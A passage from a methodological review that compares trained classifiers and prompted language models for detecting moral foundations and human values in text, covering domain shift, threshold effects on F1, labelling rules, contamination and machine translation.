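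On the Brazilian comments, by contrast, CHARM's AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.69 when MFTCXplain is left out of its training data, so about two thirds of its lead over Mformer depends on that corpus. MFTCXplain contains Portuguese tweets and focuses on hate speech, and the test comments are also in Portuguese and were collected to study hate speech. Several researchers worked on both datasets. The comments come from a platform new to CHARM, but it had already trained on their language and subject, while Mformer had trained only on English.

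Fu and Rizoiu also removed the three signals one at a time. The next table gives AUC, and its second column shows a version with none of the signals.

| Test data | No added signals | No cooperation scores | No marked evidence | No hate-speech labels | Full CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate arguments | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Rules of thumb, everyday life | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
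| Rules of thumb, chatbot answers | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Vignettes | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Cooperation theory helps with the arguments and vignettes, but AUC on both sets of rules is higher without it. Fu and Rizoiu write that removing the theory hurts performance on the rules most, which their AUC figures contradict. F1 on the rules does fall without the theory, from 0.46 to 0.41 on one set and from 0.50 to 0.44 on the other, so removing it may improve how the scores rank the rules but make the thresholds fit them less well.

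The marked evidence hardly affects AUC, but it makes the model's choices easier to check. With it, the overlap between the words CHARM relies on and the words people marked rises from 0.14 to 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match.

Removing all three signals lowers AUC on everyday rules by 0.08, while removing any one lowers it by 0.02 at most. Perhaps the remaining signals make up for the loss of one, or the extra layers may help regardless of what the signals contain. Giving CHARM shuffled cooperation scores would distinguish between these explanations, much as Yeste and Rosso did with random passages about values.

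The tests that leave out whole corpora are harder to interpret. When the Reddit comments are left out of training, AUC on the vignettes drops to 0.53, which is close to chance. AUC on the Twitter corpus also drops, from 0.87 to 0.66, even though the tweets were still in the training data. The much smaller MoralBERT reaches 0.75 on those tweets. Something probably went wrong in training the version without Reddit comments, so its scores are weak evidence about the value of Reddit data or of pooling corpora.

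### Why a high AUC can accompany a low F1

CHARM's F1 on the five outside datasets is much weaker than its AUC: 0.54 on arguments, 0.46 and 0.50 on the two sets of rules, 0.67 on vignettes and 0.38 on the Brazilian comments. Mformer shows the same pattern, with an F1 of 0.51 on arguments despite an AUC of 0.86.

Much of this follows from how rare the values are. CHARM's AUC on the everyday rules is 0.77. The estimates below assume that the scores of texts with and without a value follow two bell curves of equal width. Authority appears in 9.7% of the rules. With the best possible threshold, a classifier with this AUC would find about 45 of the 97 authority rules in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 113 of the other 903, for an F1 of 0.35. Care appears in 44% of the rules, and the same AUC allows an F1 of 0.69. The average across all five foundations is 0.45, close to the 0.46 that CHARM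 achieved. An F1 near 0.5 is therefore about what one should expect from this AUC, even if the classifier has no other fault.

In an extreme case from Fu and Rizoiu's check of 100 COVID-19 tweets, a majority of the three people who labelled the tweets saw fairness in only two of them. CHARM's AUC for fairness was 0.95, but its average precision, which is lower when more false alarms rank near the top, was 0.23. Ranking the two tweets fifth and eighth would produce both figures. That is a good ranking of 100 tweets, but six of the top eight would be false alarms.

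Rarity explains less of the result on the Brazilian comments. By the same calculation, an AUC of 0.82 should allow an average F1 of about 0.48, but CHARM scored 0.38. Fu and Rizoiu chose one threshold per foundation on validation texts and kept it for the final test, and these thresholds may not suit the comments. A researcher could recover any loss caused by the thresholds by labelling a sample of comments and setting new ones, but the loss caused by rarity would remain until the model ranks the comments better.

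## Prompted language models compared with trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns the wording, category prevalence and labelling practices of its training domain. A prompted model has learned none of these from labelled examples, so it might avoid the problems classifiers have with new domains. Its general training on huge numbers of forum posts, news articles and social media posts still seems to teach it the categories. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that they distinguish the moral foundations much as people do. These distinctions emerge in pretraining, before developers train a model to follow instructions.

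A model can distinguish loyalty from authority but still require more or less evidence of loyalty than annotators do before applying the label. Much of the conflict between the published results comes from such differences in threshold.

### Asking about all the values at once

Chen and colleagues built MoVa to test prompting on many kinds of text. It contains 16 datasets (13 labelled collections and three psychological questionnaires) and covers the moral foundations, Schwartz's values and two other theories of morality. The main models were GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public.

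The one-by-one prompt needs five requests per text to cover the five foundations, while the all-at-once prompt needs one. Across the Twitter, Reddit and news corpora, the all-at-once prompt had a significantly higher AUC. On the Reddit comments, it raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.25, depending on the foundation.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues borrowed an older method called a classifier chain. The classifiers in a chain run in sequence, and each one receives the text x plus the earlier predictions:

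ŷₗ = hₗ(x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₗ₋₁),

where hₗ is the classifier for value l. In their version, the model still judges one foundation per request, but the request also contains the all-at-once prompt's answers for the other four. The table gives F1 on the Reddit comments, averaged over three orders of the foundations.

| Foundation | One by one | One by one, with the other four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.35 | 0.58 |
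| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Sanctity | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The chain scores about as well as the all-at-once prompt, so knowing the other answers may be enough to explain the gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the fact that some values tend to occur together. But the correlations between the foundations in the three corpora are weak, ranging from 0.12 to 0.24, and even at 0.24 one label explains only about 6% of the variation in another. This alone seems unlikely to raise the score for authority from 0.17 to 0.47. The other four answers may also show the model what kind of category "authority" is, or make it more likely to find moral content of any kind.

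The wording of the all-at-once prompt may also give it an advantage. It calls every text "morality-related" and asks whether the text "involves" a foundation, while the one-by-one prompt uses the stricter word "expresses".

Adding definitions, solved examples or lists of moral words to the all-at-once prompt made no significant difference. AUC fell when the model had to give reasons before its labels. Chen and colleagues infer that the task may not need analytical reasoning. However, GPT-4o mini is not trained to reason at length, so the result may not apply to models that are.

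### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Mformer, the set of five fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers, ranks texts better than the prompted GPT-4o mini on the three corpora Mformer was trained on. GPT-4o mini usually does better on other datasets. It has a higher AUC than Mformer for all five foundations on the vignettes and on both collections of rules of thumb. On the debate arguments, it is slightly behind for loyalty (0.83 against 0.85) and sanctity (0.82 against 0.83).

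Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 50, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 of Mformer's training examples and tested each version on the same four outside datasets. With 50 or 300 examples, AUC often fell, especially for loyalty and sanctity. These two versions had probably memorised their examples, since their training loss had dropped to zero. With 3,000 examples, the model improved on care, fairness and authority but got worse on loyalty and sanctity. With 30,000, it beat Mformer in 17 of 20 comparisons (five foundations on four datasets), but the plain prompt had the best score in 12 of the 20.

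That lead is modest. The largest training run cost only about $39, but the main expense is the labels, and training on them did not reliably improve results on new kinds of text. One likely reason is that fine-tuning also teaches a model the habits of a particular group of annotators, which other groups may not share. For example, annotators of the rules of thumb labelled "It is important to be honest with others" as care. The prompted model labelled it as fairness instead, which is also defensible.

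Some of the MoVa datasets contain text written by language models, with each text labelled as supporting a given value, opposing it or being unrelated to it. The trained classifiers were two language models fine-tuned on part of the same benchmark. For the moral foundations, prompted GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 did best on a version of the test with altered wording, with an accuracy of 0.91. GPT-4o mini also did best on a separate collection of moral stories, but with an accuracy of only 0.60. For Schwartz values in chatbots' answers to adversarial questions, the fine-tuned models did better on questions like those in their training data, while the prompted models did better on questions from a new source, with an accuracy of 0.87.

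Prompting also lets a researcher add a value without labelling new training texts. Mformer cannot identify liberty because it has no classifier for that value. When Chen and colleagues added liberty to the prompt, GPT-4o mini made one error on the vignettes (F1 of 0.97). On rules of thumb drawn from chatbots' answers, it did about as well as two BERT-type classifiers trained on that dataset.

The advantage of prompting shrinks when the theory is less well known. Chen and colleagues ran the prompt on 2,436 ethnographic passages labelled with the seven kinds of cooperation from Morality-as-Cooperation. A word-counting method nearly matched the prompted model (for reciprocity, its AUC was 0.81 against 0.85) and did better for family. Including definitions in the prompt helped, unlike in the tests on moral foundations, and gave the best F1 for four of the seven categories.

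### A classifier from another platform

Someone with unlabelled Reddit comments can either prompt a language model or use a classifier trained on tweets. Skórski and Landowska (2025) tested both options in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*. They trained DeBERTa on the Twitter corpus and on the Reddit corpus, tested it on both platforms, and gave the same texts to five prompted models. A text counts as expressing a foundation if any annotator chose that foundation. The table gives F1 scores, with Claude Sonnet 4 (released by Anthropic in May 2025) as the prompted model.

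| Test texts | Foundation | DeBERTa, same platform | DeBERTa, other platform | Claude Sonnet 4, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Care | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Reddit | Fairness | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Reddit | Loyalty | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Reddit | Authority | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Reddit | Sanctity | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Twitter | Care | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Twitter | Fairness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
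| Twitter | Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Twitter | Authority | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Twitter | Sanctity | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

When DeBERTa is trained on the other platform, its score falls by an average of 0.09 on Reddit and 0.14 on Twitter. Sonnet 4 scores a further 0.03 lower on Reddit and 0.06 lower on Twitter, although it roughly ties with the DeBERTa trained on the other platform for care and loyalty on Reddit and beats it for fairness on Twitter. Skórski and Landowska conclude that fine-tuning remains superior to prompting. Their figures support this clearly when labelled texts from the same platform are available, but only weakly when they are not.

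F1 is the fairest basis for this comparison. The paper also lists error rates for DeBERTa, but they were calculated at a different threshold from its precision and recall. For care on Reddit, the paper lists 16% of cases as missed, but the 72% recall it reports implies 28%. Comparing these error rates with those of the prompted models would make DeBERTa look better than it is.

The trained classifiers also had an advantage that has little to do with understanding text. Both versions of DeBERTa were trained on labels that mark a value as present if even one annotator chose it, so they learned to report faint hints of a value. A simple prompt doesn't convey this rule. When Skórski and Landowska added instructions meant to reduce missed values, Claude Sonnet 3.7 nearly matched the borrowed classifier on Twitter, with an average F1 of 0.59 against 0.60. The share of loyalty tweets it missed fell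 from 71% to 44%, while the share of other tweets it wrongly labelled as loyalty rose from 7% to 27%. On Reddit, the same instructions lowered its F1 for loyalty from 0.38 to 0.32. Loyalty appears in 11% of the Reddit comments and 31% of the tweets, according to Chen and colleagues, so a rise in the false alarm rate lowers F1 more on Reddit.

The choice of prompt can matter more than the choice of model. On the Reddit comments, GPT-4o mini's F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.39 for loyalty and from 0.12 to 0.35 for sanctity with the chain that Chen and colleagues used instead of the simple prompt. They also report that small changes in wording moved AUC by at most 0.01. This is compatible with the large differences in F1, because a prompt can make a model answer yes much more often without changing which texts it ranks as most likely to express a value.

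AUC is therefore a better measure of what a prompted model can recognise. Skórski and Landowska collected only yes-or-no answers from the prompted models, but Chen and colleagues extracted probabilities from GPT-4o mini. The next table compares their results on Reddit with those for DeBERTa.

| Foundation | DeBERTa trained on Reddit | DeBERTa trained on Twitter | GPT-4o mini, all-at-once prompt |
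|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Fairness | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Loyalty | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Authority | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Sanctity | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The two tests may not use exactly the same comments, so gaps of 0.02 mean little. Even so, a small prompted model ranks Reddit comments at least as well as a classifier trained on 35,000 tweets. Setting thresholds may therefore be a better use of a small labelled sample than fine-tuning, given GPT-4o mini's results with 50 and 300 examples.

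Prompted models have probably improved relative to classifiers applied outside their training data. In *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) compared a prompted GPT-3 with RoBERTa classifiers on the three parts of the Reddit corpus: everyday life, US politics and French politics. They trained each classifier on one part and tested it on the other two. Across the five foundations, the classifiers had a higher F1 than GPT-3 in 24 of 30 comparisons. For fairness in French politics, GPT-3 scored 0.33 and the classifiers 0.45 and 0.50. However, changing topic within Reddit is a smaller change than switching platforms, so GPT-3 was compared with stronger classifiers than the prompted models in the later tests were.

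### Why Claude misses 54% of loyalty in one paper and 9% in another

*The Moral Gap* finds that language models systematically overlook moral content. A second paper by the same two researchers, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that language models overlook far less of it than human annotators do. On Reddit comments about loyalty, Claude Sonnet 4 misses 53.5% of the cases in the first paper and 8.7% in the second.

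The two papers define a true case differently. In the first, a comment counts if at least one annotator labelled it as loyalty, so many doubtful comments are included. About 11% of the Reddit comments qualify. In the parts of the corpus that Bulla and colleagues kept, only about 3% have loyalty as a majority label. Suppose a model finds 90% of that clear 3% and 30% of the remaining 8%. It would find 5.1 of every 11 cases and miss 54%, even though it misses only 10% of the comments that most annotators labelled as loyalty.

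In the second paper, Skorski and Landowska estimate the truth statistically. They assume that every annotator has a personal tendency to miss a value or to see it where it is absent, and they estimate these tendencies together with the true labels. For text i, the probability that the true label is k is proportional to

πₖ × (the product, over all annotators j, of θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)),

where πₖ is the prevalence of label k, yᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer, and θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) is the probability that this annotator gives that answer when the truth is k. The vote of someone who rarely raises false alarms counts for more than the vote of someone who often does. This is a reasonable way to handle disagreement, and it avoids treating one careless click as the truth.

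However, Skorski and Landowska enter each language model into this calculation as one more annotator, so the model's answers help determine the labels they use to score it. Human answers also help determine the labels, but a language model labels every text, and there are only about 3.4 human votes per Reddit comment and 1.3 per news passage to balance it.

The reported error rates show how much one extra vote can matter. On average, human annotators miss 52.4% of loyalty comments and wrongly flag 5.4% of the rest, while Sonnet 4 misses 8.7% and wrongly flags 19.5%. If 10% of comments truly express loyalty, a comment that one person labelled as loyalty and two did not has a 0.23 probability of expressing it, based on the human votes alone. A yes from Sonnet 4 raises the probability to 0.58. A no lowers it to 0.03, because the model's miss rate is low. The method therefore tends to move the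 estimated truth on disputed comments towards the model's answer.

A fairer test would estimate the true labels from the human votes alone, then score the model against them. Sonnet 4 might still do well, because the any-annotator rule exaggerates its misses, but the 8.7% is probably too low.

Sonnet 4 also gave different answers in the two experiments, probably because the prompts differed. Its false-alarm rate of 19.5% in the second paper means that it labelled at least 19.5% of the Reddit comments as loyalty, while the error rates in the first paper imply about 14% with the simple prompt. The scoring method therefore cannot account for the whole gap. Neither paper scores one set of answers by both methods, which would show how much the prompts and the scoring method each contribute.

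Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to judge posts in which the models had found substantially more moral content than the annotators, and the expert sided with the models in most cases. These posts can show that annotators miss moral content, but not how often the models miss what annotators saw. Some of the published examples are also debatable. Sonnet 4 assigned all five foundations to a Reddit comment that calls a breach of a therapist's confidentiality "immoral and extremely disrespectful." It included sanctity on the grounds that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred, a label many readers would consider a false alarm.

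False alarms matter in practice even if the second paper's error rates are right. If 10% of comments express loyalty, and a model finds 91.3% of them but wrongly flags 19.5% of the others, only about a third of the comments it flags express loyalty. Skorski and Landowska rank models and people by balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of positive cases and the percentage of negative cases classified correctly. This measure does not account for how common the value is, so it can be high (86% for Sonnet 4 here) when most of the flags are wrong.

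### Scoring people and models against the same labels

Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, avoided the circularity when comparing people with models. They removed one annotator at a time, took the majority view of the others as the reference, and scored both the removed annotator and the models against it. On Reddit comments about everyday life, GPT-4 reached an average F1, weighted towards the more frequent moral foundations, of 0.66, compared with 0.59 for the human annotators. GPT-4 scored 0.69, close to the 0.71 reached by the best annotator for each foundation.

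This supports a milder claim than the one in *Beyond Human Judgment*. GPT-4 predicts a group of readers' judgments slightly better than a typical member of the group does. As Bulla and colleagues point out, this can happen because its answers are closer to the average judgment than one person's are, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the model detects moral content that people miss. The test was also relatively easy because they left out French politics, on which annotators agreed too little, and dropped every comment that some annotators had called moral and others nonmoral.

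Their scores against majority labels also show that the choice of labels affects which errors a study finds. For loyalty, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.26, so it found most of the cases, but about three in four of its flags were wrong. Under the any-annotator rule, Skórski and Landowska found mostly missed cases. The two studies used different models, but stricter labels would have this effect on any model, because a text that only a minority of annotators marked no longer counts as a case. A model that passes over such a text is then correct, and one that flags it raises a false alarm.

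Prompting removes the dependence on a labelled training domain, but performance can still vary by topic. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.61 on everyday life and 0.49 on US politics, without training on labels from either topic. Bulla and colleagues attribute the difference to lower agreement among annotators about politics.

They also found that splitting the task helped some models. When GPT-4 first decided whether a comment was moral at all and named the foundations only if it was, its average F1 over both topics rose from 0.50 to 0.55. GPT-3.5 got slightly worse with the same steps. Solved examples raised the score of Mixtral, a smaller open model, from 0.43 to 0.48, but did not significantly help GPT-4o mini in tests by Chen and colleagues. A prompt that works for one model therefore needs checking before use with another.

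### Test sets that the models may have seen

All these comparisons assume that the test texts are new to the prompted model. The main corpora have been public for years, and companies train language models on much of the public internet. A model's training data may therefore include some of the test tweets or vignettes, perhaps with their labels. If so, some of its success on "new" domains could come from memorization, an effect researchers call contamination.

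Memorised labels probably play little part in the Twitter corpus results, because a model that had memorised them would score far above the 0.43 that Sonnet 4 reached for loyalty. High accuracy on the reworded texts in MoVa is also evidence against word-for-word recall. Memorisation is more plausible for the vignettes, which psychologists published in 2015, each written to illustrate a single foundation. An F1 of 0.97 for liberty would be expected if a model had memorised them, but the vignettes are also unusually clear examples, which could produce the same score without memorisation.

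Chen and colleagues suggest in passing that the ethnographic dataset may be harder partly because fewer people use it, so less of it was in GPT-4o mini's training data. That would also explain why definitions helped with this dataset but not with the moral foundations. A model's familiarity with a theory is a legitimate advantage because it helps researchers with any text, whereas the advantage of familiarity with the test items disappears on a new collection. Testing models on texts written after their training ended, with unpublished labels, would separate the two effects.

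Some texts never get a label because a content filter rejects them. In additional experiments by Skorski and Landowska, the filter on Microsoft's Azure service rejected about 10% of the tweets as abusive or sexual. For the models in their main results, filters affected less than 1% of the texts. Abusive posts often contain moral language, so discarding them could distort an estimate of how common a value is.

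Most of the models in these experiments, like those that Yeste and Rosso prompted, date from 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, Fu and Rizoiu still used GPT-4o mini for their language-model baselines for CHARM, once with the MoVa prompt and once fine-tuned. A newer model may well rank texts better, but it can still mislabel them if its threshold for assigning a label differs from the annotators'. GPT-5 mini, the newest model that Skorski and Landowska tested, had an average balanced accuracy of 69% over the five foundations on news, compared with 84% for the older and larger Llama 4 Maverick.

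## Tests across countries, languages and types of source

Social scientists often want to compare values between countries, but most labelled texts are in English and many of their topics are American. Researchers therefore need to know whether a classifier trained on American texts works on texts from elsewhere, and whether translation preserves the cues it relies on. A test can change the country alone by using Indian blogs written in English, or the language alone by translating American tweets into Polish.

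### An American classifier on African, Chinese and Indian arguments

*Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) trained BERT on 4,240 American arguments and tested it without retraining on arguments from Africa, China and India. Each argument has a conclusion (such as "Rapists should be tortured"), a premise, and a stance for or against. The labels are 54 narrow values, such as having privacy, grouped into 20 categories (Schwartz's refined 19 plus objectivity).

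Crowdworkers had written the American arguments on 71 set topics. Kiesel and colleagues took the African arguments from editorials on a pan-African news site, the Chinese ones from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and the Indian ones from an English-language blog that helps readers prepare for group discussions. They translated the Chinese arguments, so all of BERT's input was in English.

The table gives macro-F1. "Flag everything" is a baseline that assigns all 20 categories to every argument.

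| Test set | Arguments | Different conclusions | Flag everything, 20 categories | BERT, 20 categories | BERT, 54 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 503 | 7 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Africa | 50 | 23 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| China | 100 | 12 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| India | 100 | 40 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

On the 20 categories, BERT scored slightly higher on all three foreign sets than on the American one. On the 54 narrow values, it scored lower on the African and Chinese sets and higher on the Indian one. Kiesel and colleagues suggest that the Indian arguments are easier because the blog's writers edit them for clarity. The categories are rarer in the Indian set, as its low baseline shows. This would normally reduce F1, so prevalence doesn't explain the Indian result.

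The American score is a weak standard of comparison. To see whether the classifier could handle new topics, Kiesel and colleagues tested it on American arguments with seven conclusions absent from its training data. The mix of values in those arguments also differed from the training set. BERT's lead over the baseline on this American test set is not statistically significant for the 20 categories (p = 0.117). All four tests therefore involve unfamiliar topics, and the results suggest that changing the country as well reduced performance only slightly more. They don't show how BERT would perform on familiar American topics.

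### What 50 or 100 arguments can show

If a category appears in 20% of the arguments and BERT finds 60% of those cases, it finds six out of ten in the African set. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 0.31 to 0.83. The interval is 0.39 to 0.78 for the Chinese and Indian sets, which have 100 arguments each, and 0.50 to 0.69 for the 503 American arguments. Recall would have to differ by about 0.32 between the American and African sets before chance became an unlikely explanation. Between the American set and the Chinese or Indian set, the difference would have to be about 0.24.

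These estimates are optimistic because they treat every argument as independent. The 100 Chinese arguments cover only 12 conclusions, and several of them concern the same "996" overtime system (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week). If BERT misclassifies one of these arguments, it may well misclassify the others.

An average over many categories is steadier than the score for one, but it still depends on a few texts. Only one African argument expresses tradition. Whether a model classifies it correctly could change the F1 for tradition from 0 to 1 and the African average by 0.06, more than the gap between the African and American scores. The averages also cover different categories, because the scoring leaves out those that no argument in a set expresses. The African average omits stimulation, hedonism, nature and interpersonal conformity, and the Chinese average omits stimulation and tradition.

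When Kiesel and colleagues combine the four sets, BERT's lead over the baseline is significant (p < 0.001), which shows that BERT learned something that carries over. It is therefore unlikely to fail completely outside the United States, but a moderate loss in one country, or a large one for a single value, could easily go unnoticed.

Chen and colleagues later gave the same test sets to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, with definitions of all 20 categories in the prompt. On the American arguments, GPT-4o mini had the higher macro-F1 of the two, at 0.44, and both models beat BERT's 0.34. DeepSeek-V3 did best on the African, Chinese and Indian arguments. Chen and colleagues calculated macro-F1 from average precision and average recall, which can give a higher figure than averaging the separate F1 scores. But BERT's published precision (0.39) and recall (0.30) also give 0.34 by this method, so the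 difference in method doesn't explain the two models' lead over BERT on the American set.

The prompted models therefore outperform BERT even on arguments from the United States, where BERT's training data came from. DeepSeek-V3's lead over GPT-4o mini on the foreign sets is weaker evidence, because these sets are so small. Neither model was trained on the American labels, so the only obvious reason for either to do better on the American arguments is that their general training may have included more American text.

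### American readers labelled every argument

Kiesel and colleagues recruited only annotators in the United States, to make sure they knew English well. The annotators imagined someone making the argument and being asked "Why is that good?" They then decided, for each of the 54 values, whether the person might give that value as an answer. In one Chinese argument, for instance, fraudsters use leaked personal information to gain people's trust. Its labels are privacy, a stable society and compliance with rules.

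A high score on the Chinese set therefore shows that BERT can predict how Americans read translated Chinese arguments. Chinese readers might choose other values, which this test would not detect. In the experiment by Hanel and colleagues, travelling meant pleasure to most Brazilians and freedom to most British participants. If British people labelled all the texts about travel, a classifier could learn to label them "freedom" and score equally well on Brazilian and British texts, even though many Brazilians would disagree with those labels.

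Kiesel and colleagues acknowledge this risk and write that checking for bias requires annotators from different cultures. They also warn that none of the four sets is representative of its culture. The sets are useful for testing whether a classifier works on text from a new source, which is a narrower question than whether it can identify values in African or Chinese texts generally.

### A new source changes several things at once

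The sets differ in much more than country. The value "a world at peace" appears in 26% of the African arguments and none of the Chinese ones, and "wealth" appears in 19% of the Chinese arguments and 3% of the Indian ones. These gaps may be weak evidence of national priorities, because editorial writers choose different subjects from people answering questions online. The premises also average 28 words in the African set and 18.5 in the American one.

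The dataset for ValueEval'23, the 2023 competition on value detection, has the same problem on a larger scale. According to *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, the main training, validation and test sets all draw on the same three sources in similar proportions: the American arguments, the Indian blog, and a platform where citizens debated the future of the European Union. The European platform accepted proposals in 24 languages, but the organisers used only those originally in English, so this source adds European topics without testing other languages.

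The organisers kept three further sources out of training to test how well systems perform on unfamiliar text. They used the 100 Zhihu arguments for validation, and 80 arguments from *The New York Times* and 279 from the *Nahj al-Balagha* for testing. The *Nahj al-Balagha* is a collection of sermons, letters and sayings attributed to Ali ibn Abi Talib, an early Islamic leader. The organisers chose these three sources because they differ from the main ones in written form and ethical reasoning.

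This makes the test demanding, but it doesn't show which difference causes an error. The team that prepared the religious arguments worked from Farsi translations of the Arabic. They copied 181 premises word for word, condensed another 121 from longer passages, and wrote the conclusions themselves. They also reworded a few premises to oppose the conclusion, so that the set would contain enough opposing arguments. In one of the resulting arguments, the conclusion is that we should help the poor in secret, and the opposing premise is that helping openly encourages others to do the same.

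A classifier could misread this argument because the moral reasoning is unfamiliar, because the text was translated twice, or because the team condensed the original. The American newspaper articles are a useful comparison because they are a different type of text but involve no distant culture or translation. If a system did equally badly on the newspaper and the religious text, there would be little reason to blame religion or culture for its errors. But with only 80 newspaper arguments, this comparison would again detect only large differences.

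A varied collection can still make a better training set. A standard BERT model scores higher on the 2023 collection than on the original one by Kiesel and colleagues, even though the newer task seems harder, since assigning every value to every argument scores lower on it. The organisers attribute BERT's improvement to the larger amount of data. The test arguments also changed, so we can't tell from the two BERT scores how much of the improvement came from more arguments and how much from more sources.

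When a different team labels each language in a collection, as in ValuesML, differences in performance between languages could also come from differences in labelling. Likewise, CHARM's gain on Brazilian comments could come from either the language or the subject of its training tweets.

### Changing the language and nothing else

Machine translation can change the language of a text while keeping everything else the same. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 posts from the Reddit and Twitter moral-foundations corpora into Polish, for about $200. Each Polish post kept the labels of its English original. The two versions therefore have the same writers, topics, annotators and prevalence of each foundation.

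Skórski first measured how much of the meaning survived, using LaBSE, a model trained to represent a sentence and its translation by similar lists of numbers. If u and v are the lists for an English post and its translation, their cosine similarity is

u·v / (|u||v|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The average was 0.889, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs, and researchers usually treat anything above 0.80 as a close match. The hurricane tweets had the lowest average (0.843) and the Black Lives Matter tweets the highest (0.921).

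A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), checks whether posts that are similar to each other in English are also similar in Polish. Let X and Y be tables with one row per post, containing the English and Polish lists, with each column shifted to have a mean of zero. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the posts have the same arrangement in both languages, apart from rotation and overall scale. The result was 0.860.

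Both figures probably overstate somewhat how well the sentences themselves were translated. Skórski told the model to leave hashtags, usernames and web addresses unchanged, so part of many tweets is identical in both languages. At least 5% of the Baltimore tweets have a similarity that rounds to 1.000, presumably because they contained almost nothing to translate.

Claude Sonnet also graded about 200 translations from each topic and found no problems in 94.6% of them. This is weaker evidence, because the same family of models produced the translations and may miss its own mistakes. A manual review found grammatical errors and changes of tone. In one Reddit post, for example, the neutral "sleeping with her" became a much coarser Polish expression. A change like this keeps the facts of the story but could affect whether a reader sees degradation in it.

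### How well classifiers work on the translations

For each language, Skórski trained a simple classifier on the LaBSE representations and tested it on unseen posts in that language. The table gives AUC over all the topics on each platform.

| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
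| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

Translation lowers AUC by 0.02 at most in these figures. Combining the topics may hide some of the loss, because a classifier can rank tweets fairly well by recognising their topic. For example, annotators saw sanctity in 53% of the #MeToo tweets but 9% of the Baltimore ones, and the untranslated hashtags show the topic of many of these tweets in either language. Within single topics, the median loss is 0.018 and the largest 0.047, for authority in the All Lives Matter tweets. The hate-speech tweets add little evidence, because the simple classifier is close to chance on them in English too.

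LaBSE's training also favours a small gap, because it gives the classifier similar numbers for both versions, and the classifier will then tend to give similar answers. Skórski therefore fine-tuned a multilingual version of DeBERTa on each language, without LaBSE. The gap was again below 0.02 for care on Reddit and fairness on Twitter, so the result is unlikely to come only from the choice of LaBSE.

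These losses are much smaller than the average drop of about 0.08 in AUC when Skórski and Landowska moved DeBERTa between Twitter and Reddit. The results are not fully comparable, because Skórski retrained the classifiers on Polish, whereas the DeBERTa models had no training on the new platform. A classifier trained on English and used directly on Polish might lose more. Still, researchers who can translate the training data have less reason to worry about translation than about a change of platform.

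The 2024 ValuesML competition provides some support from the opposite direction. People labelled the texts in their mother tongue before the texts were translated into English, and the winners did equally well on average with the originals and the translations.

Skórski attributes the larger loss for authority to real differences in how Polish people express it. The experiment can't show this, because it used posts translated into Polish, and no Polish person wrote or labelled any of them. A simpler explanation is that some cues for authority are harder to translate, or that the models represent them less well in Polish. The loss also isn't always largest for authority. In the hurricane tweets, it was 0.038 for fairness and 0.025 for authority.

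The study therefore shows that translated training data preserves most of what a classifier needs to reproduce American labels. It is still unknown whether the Polish classifier works on posts by Polish writers, as judged by Polish readers. Skórski proposes having trained native speakers relabel a sample, which would show how often Polish readers agree with the original labels. Testing the classifier on posts originally written in Polish would be a separate step.

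### Separating the text from the reader

In a crossed design, readers from each country would label texts from both countries. India and the United States would be a convenient pair, since writers in both can argue in English. Researchers would give the writers the same list of topics, then ask Indian and American readers to label every argument.

Let A(t, r) be the AUC of a classifier trained on American arguments with American labels, when the test arguments come from country t and the labels from readers in country r. The effect of changing only the text is

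A(US, US) − A(India, US),

and the effect of changing only the readers is

A(US, US) − A(US, India).

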